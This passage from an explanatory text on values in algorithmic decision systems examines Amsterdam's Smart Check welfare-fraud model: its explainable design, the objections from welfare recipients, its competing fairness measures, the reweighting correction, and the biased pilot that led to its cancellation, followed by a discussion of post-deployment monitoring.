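| 2 | Interactive training | Yes, with practice applications |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the system's latest action, on request | Yes, the main reasons for a score |
| 4 | An explanation of what it would do in a situation the user describes | No |
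| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs | No |

The software reaches level 3 for users. If it kept no records, it could still get 0 for accident investigators, and because each group has a separate grade, the bank couldn't hide that 0 in a good average. A buyer can also require specific levels in a contract, such as level 4 for users and level 3 for investigators.

The grades mostly reflect which features a system has. A button that gives the officer a misleading explanation can get the same grade as one that gives a good explanation, so the bank would still need tests like those in the hierarchy. The refused applicant also doesn't fit neatly into any of the five audiences, because she doesn't operate the system but the decision affects her much more than it would a bystander.

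### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam tried hard to build Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, around ethical principles. Three newsrooms, including MIT Technology Review, investigated the project together. Their account is in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the calculations are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The Dutch newspaper Trouw summed up the city's approach as no secrecy and no biased algorithms.

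Amsterdam had reason to be careful. A national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In the city, caseworkers passed doubtful welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

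Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworkers' first screening. Its functional goal was to send fewer people to investigators while finding a higher proportion of faulty applications. The economic goal was to save a projected €2.4 million a year. The ethical goals were to avoid bias and to make the reasons for each flag visible.

For explainability, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, the additive model with one readable curve per feature. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The city referred anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. Because the city disclosed the model, the journalists could invent an applicant and see her score.

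The training data was less satisfactory. It came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had labelled cases partly by subjective judgement. They labelled more than half of the cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

### What did welfare recipients object to?

In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory and that the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It also complained of a lack of transparency and democratic control. In its letter, the council said only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

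The city removed age and some other variables but continued. In terms of the values hierarchy, it treated the objections as faults in the requirements, while the council mainly objected to profiling applicants at all, which no choice of variables could resolve. Elected city councillors had little say either, since they learned of the pilot only in the month the city planned to start it.

### Which kind of fairness?

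In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications. Investigators re-examined the people it flagged, without consequences for them, to find out which flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the original model:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged / everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged / everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
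| False positive rate | wrongly flagged / people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged / everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the false positive share as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On this measure, non-Dutch people were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

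A drawback of this choice, which isn't obvious from the name, is that the false positive share divides by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigating. The table implies that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would have met the city's standard exactly. But among applicants who needed no investigation, 28% of the Dutch and 37% of the others would have been flagged.

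The measures are connected by a simple formula, in which p is the proportion of the group that really needs investigating:

false positive rate = share flagged × false discovery rate / (1 − p)

If p differs between groups, a model that makes mistakes can't equalise the other three quantities at once. A poor model can sometimes improve on several measures together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it claims that reducing bias on one measure must increase it on another, though the conflict did appear in Amsterdam.

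### Correcting the model

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. Suppose it had records of 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. A standard method would count each Western applicant who needed investigating as 1.25 people and each non-Western one as 0.83. Among applicants who didn't need investigating, it would count each Western applicant as 0.83 and each non-Western one as 1.25. In the reweighted data, half of each group would need investigating, so the model would be less likely to treat signs of a foreign background as signs of a problem.

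This worked on the earlier applications, nearly eliminating the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city hadn't examined.

Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* that such corrections can go wrong because they equalise error rates regardless of what caused the difference. If caseworkers' prejudice influenced the old labels, nobody knows which labels are wrong, so equalising error rates will help the right people only by luck. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also pointed out that a model could be fair to migrants as a group but unfair to migrant women.

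The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they automate. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, roughly the opposite of the original model's bias. The test let the city compare Smart Check with its caseworkers' actual decisions instead of assuming those were unbiased.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications.

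The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile, partly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two methods on the same applications.

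Both accounts may be right about bias. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men. That is 22% more women than men, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in ten. A pilot of this size could give reason to suspect bias but could not show whether the model was biased.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The project's manager had wanted to test for about another year. Cost doesn't seem to have been the deciding factor, since the city estimated it had spent about €535,000, which the projected savings, if achieved, would have covered in under three months.

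### What did transparency achieve?

Smart Check did well on design publicity, at least towards the journalists. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city immediately gave them everything they requested, whereas other agencies had stalled for months or years. The public got less information from *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. It lists the data sources and the checks by staff, along with claims that the model treated groups more equally and judged applications better than employees did, but it gives no figures to support either claim. When the entry was last edited, in September 2025, almost two years after the city gave up on the model, it still listed these advantages and left out the pilot's results.

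Openness allowed outsiders to confirm the original bias, find the effect on parents and learn that the caseworkers were biased too. Most of these findings came from counting outcomes by group, which the city could also have done with an opaque model. The outsiders still had to trust the city, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city ran the journalists' tests itself, and it couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

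None of this repaired the subjective labels or settled whether the city should profile people who apply for welfare. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had documented, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. De Zwart objected to the goal itself, asking why the city didn't instead build a system to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Design publicity makes such an objection possible, but the city still has to be willing to change the goal.

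### What do developers find hard?

Amsterdam's developers had an unusual amount of support but still had to make choices that were as much political as technical. Practitioners elsewhere have described similar difficulties. In 2021, Sanderson and colleagues interviewed scientists and engineers at CSIRO and compared the interviewees' work with eight principles proposed by the Australian government, including transparency, fairness and contestability. They were concerned with the gap between such principles and techniques that developers could readily use.

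Five years later, developers have many more techniques, but the gap remains. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in and around the Dutch public sector and found that one of their greatest difficulties was judging proportionality, or whether a system's benefits justify the disadvantage it causes some groups. Several said this decision should not be theirs and felt that organisations sometimes left too much of it to developers.

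They also struggled to present figures to the people who should decide. If a system selects 25% of one group and 30% of another, a developer can truthfully call this a difference of five percentage points or of 20%, and the audience may react quite differently to each. Some found it hard to connect an error rate with anything the organisation cares about, such as hours saved. They wanted to learn from other organisations' decisions, but organisations usually discuss these in private.

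These problems arise in the middle of the values hierarchy, where someone has to decide what fairness or transparency requires in a particular case. More testing software won't help much with that decision. At the bank, senior managers could hear from applicants, choose the norms and pass marks, and sign a record of their reasons. Engineers would then build the tests and report the results.

### How can a value be lost after deployment?

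Smart Check met its fairness requirement on old applications and apparently missed it on new ones a year or so later. A system that passes every test at launch can stop serving its value in several ways:

- **The model changes.** The bank retrains it every spring, but the letters still offer advice based on last year's model.
- **The people change.** More self-employed people apply, and the letters, which the bank tested on employees, mean little to them.
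- **The use changes.** The bank starts using its credit score to close accounts as well, and nobody writes letters for that.
- **The staff change their habits.** Officers who once read the reasons for each score begin to sign without looking.

A system can pass the same test every year while serving the principle less and less. Buijsman cites a simulation by Liu and colleagues (2018) in which a lender approved loans to two groups at equal rates, which is a common measure of fairness. The poorer group received proportionally more loans that its members couldn't afford, so they defaulted more often and the financial gap between the groups grew.

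Van de Poel's distinction between intended, embodied and realised values also helps to find the right remedy here. If equal approval rates are making poor customers poorer, the bank needs to reconsider what it intended rather than retrain its staff, because the system is doing what its designers asked.

To notice any of this, the bank has to repeat its tests after each update or new use, and at regular intervals in between. It should decide in advance what result would make it suspend the system and who can give the order, since a bad score is easier to excuse once customers depend on the product. Amsterdam had a similar arrangement, in which the team knew that the project would end if it couldn't correct the bias, and an alderman had the authority to end it.

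Monitoring detects some problems only after they have harmed people. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts says that one can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. A bank can reduce the harm by first running a new model alongside the old procedure without acting on its results, as Amsterdam did in 2022. But the bank wouldn't learn how applicants and staff respond to the model's decisions, so it would still find some problems only after people had received wrong decisions.
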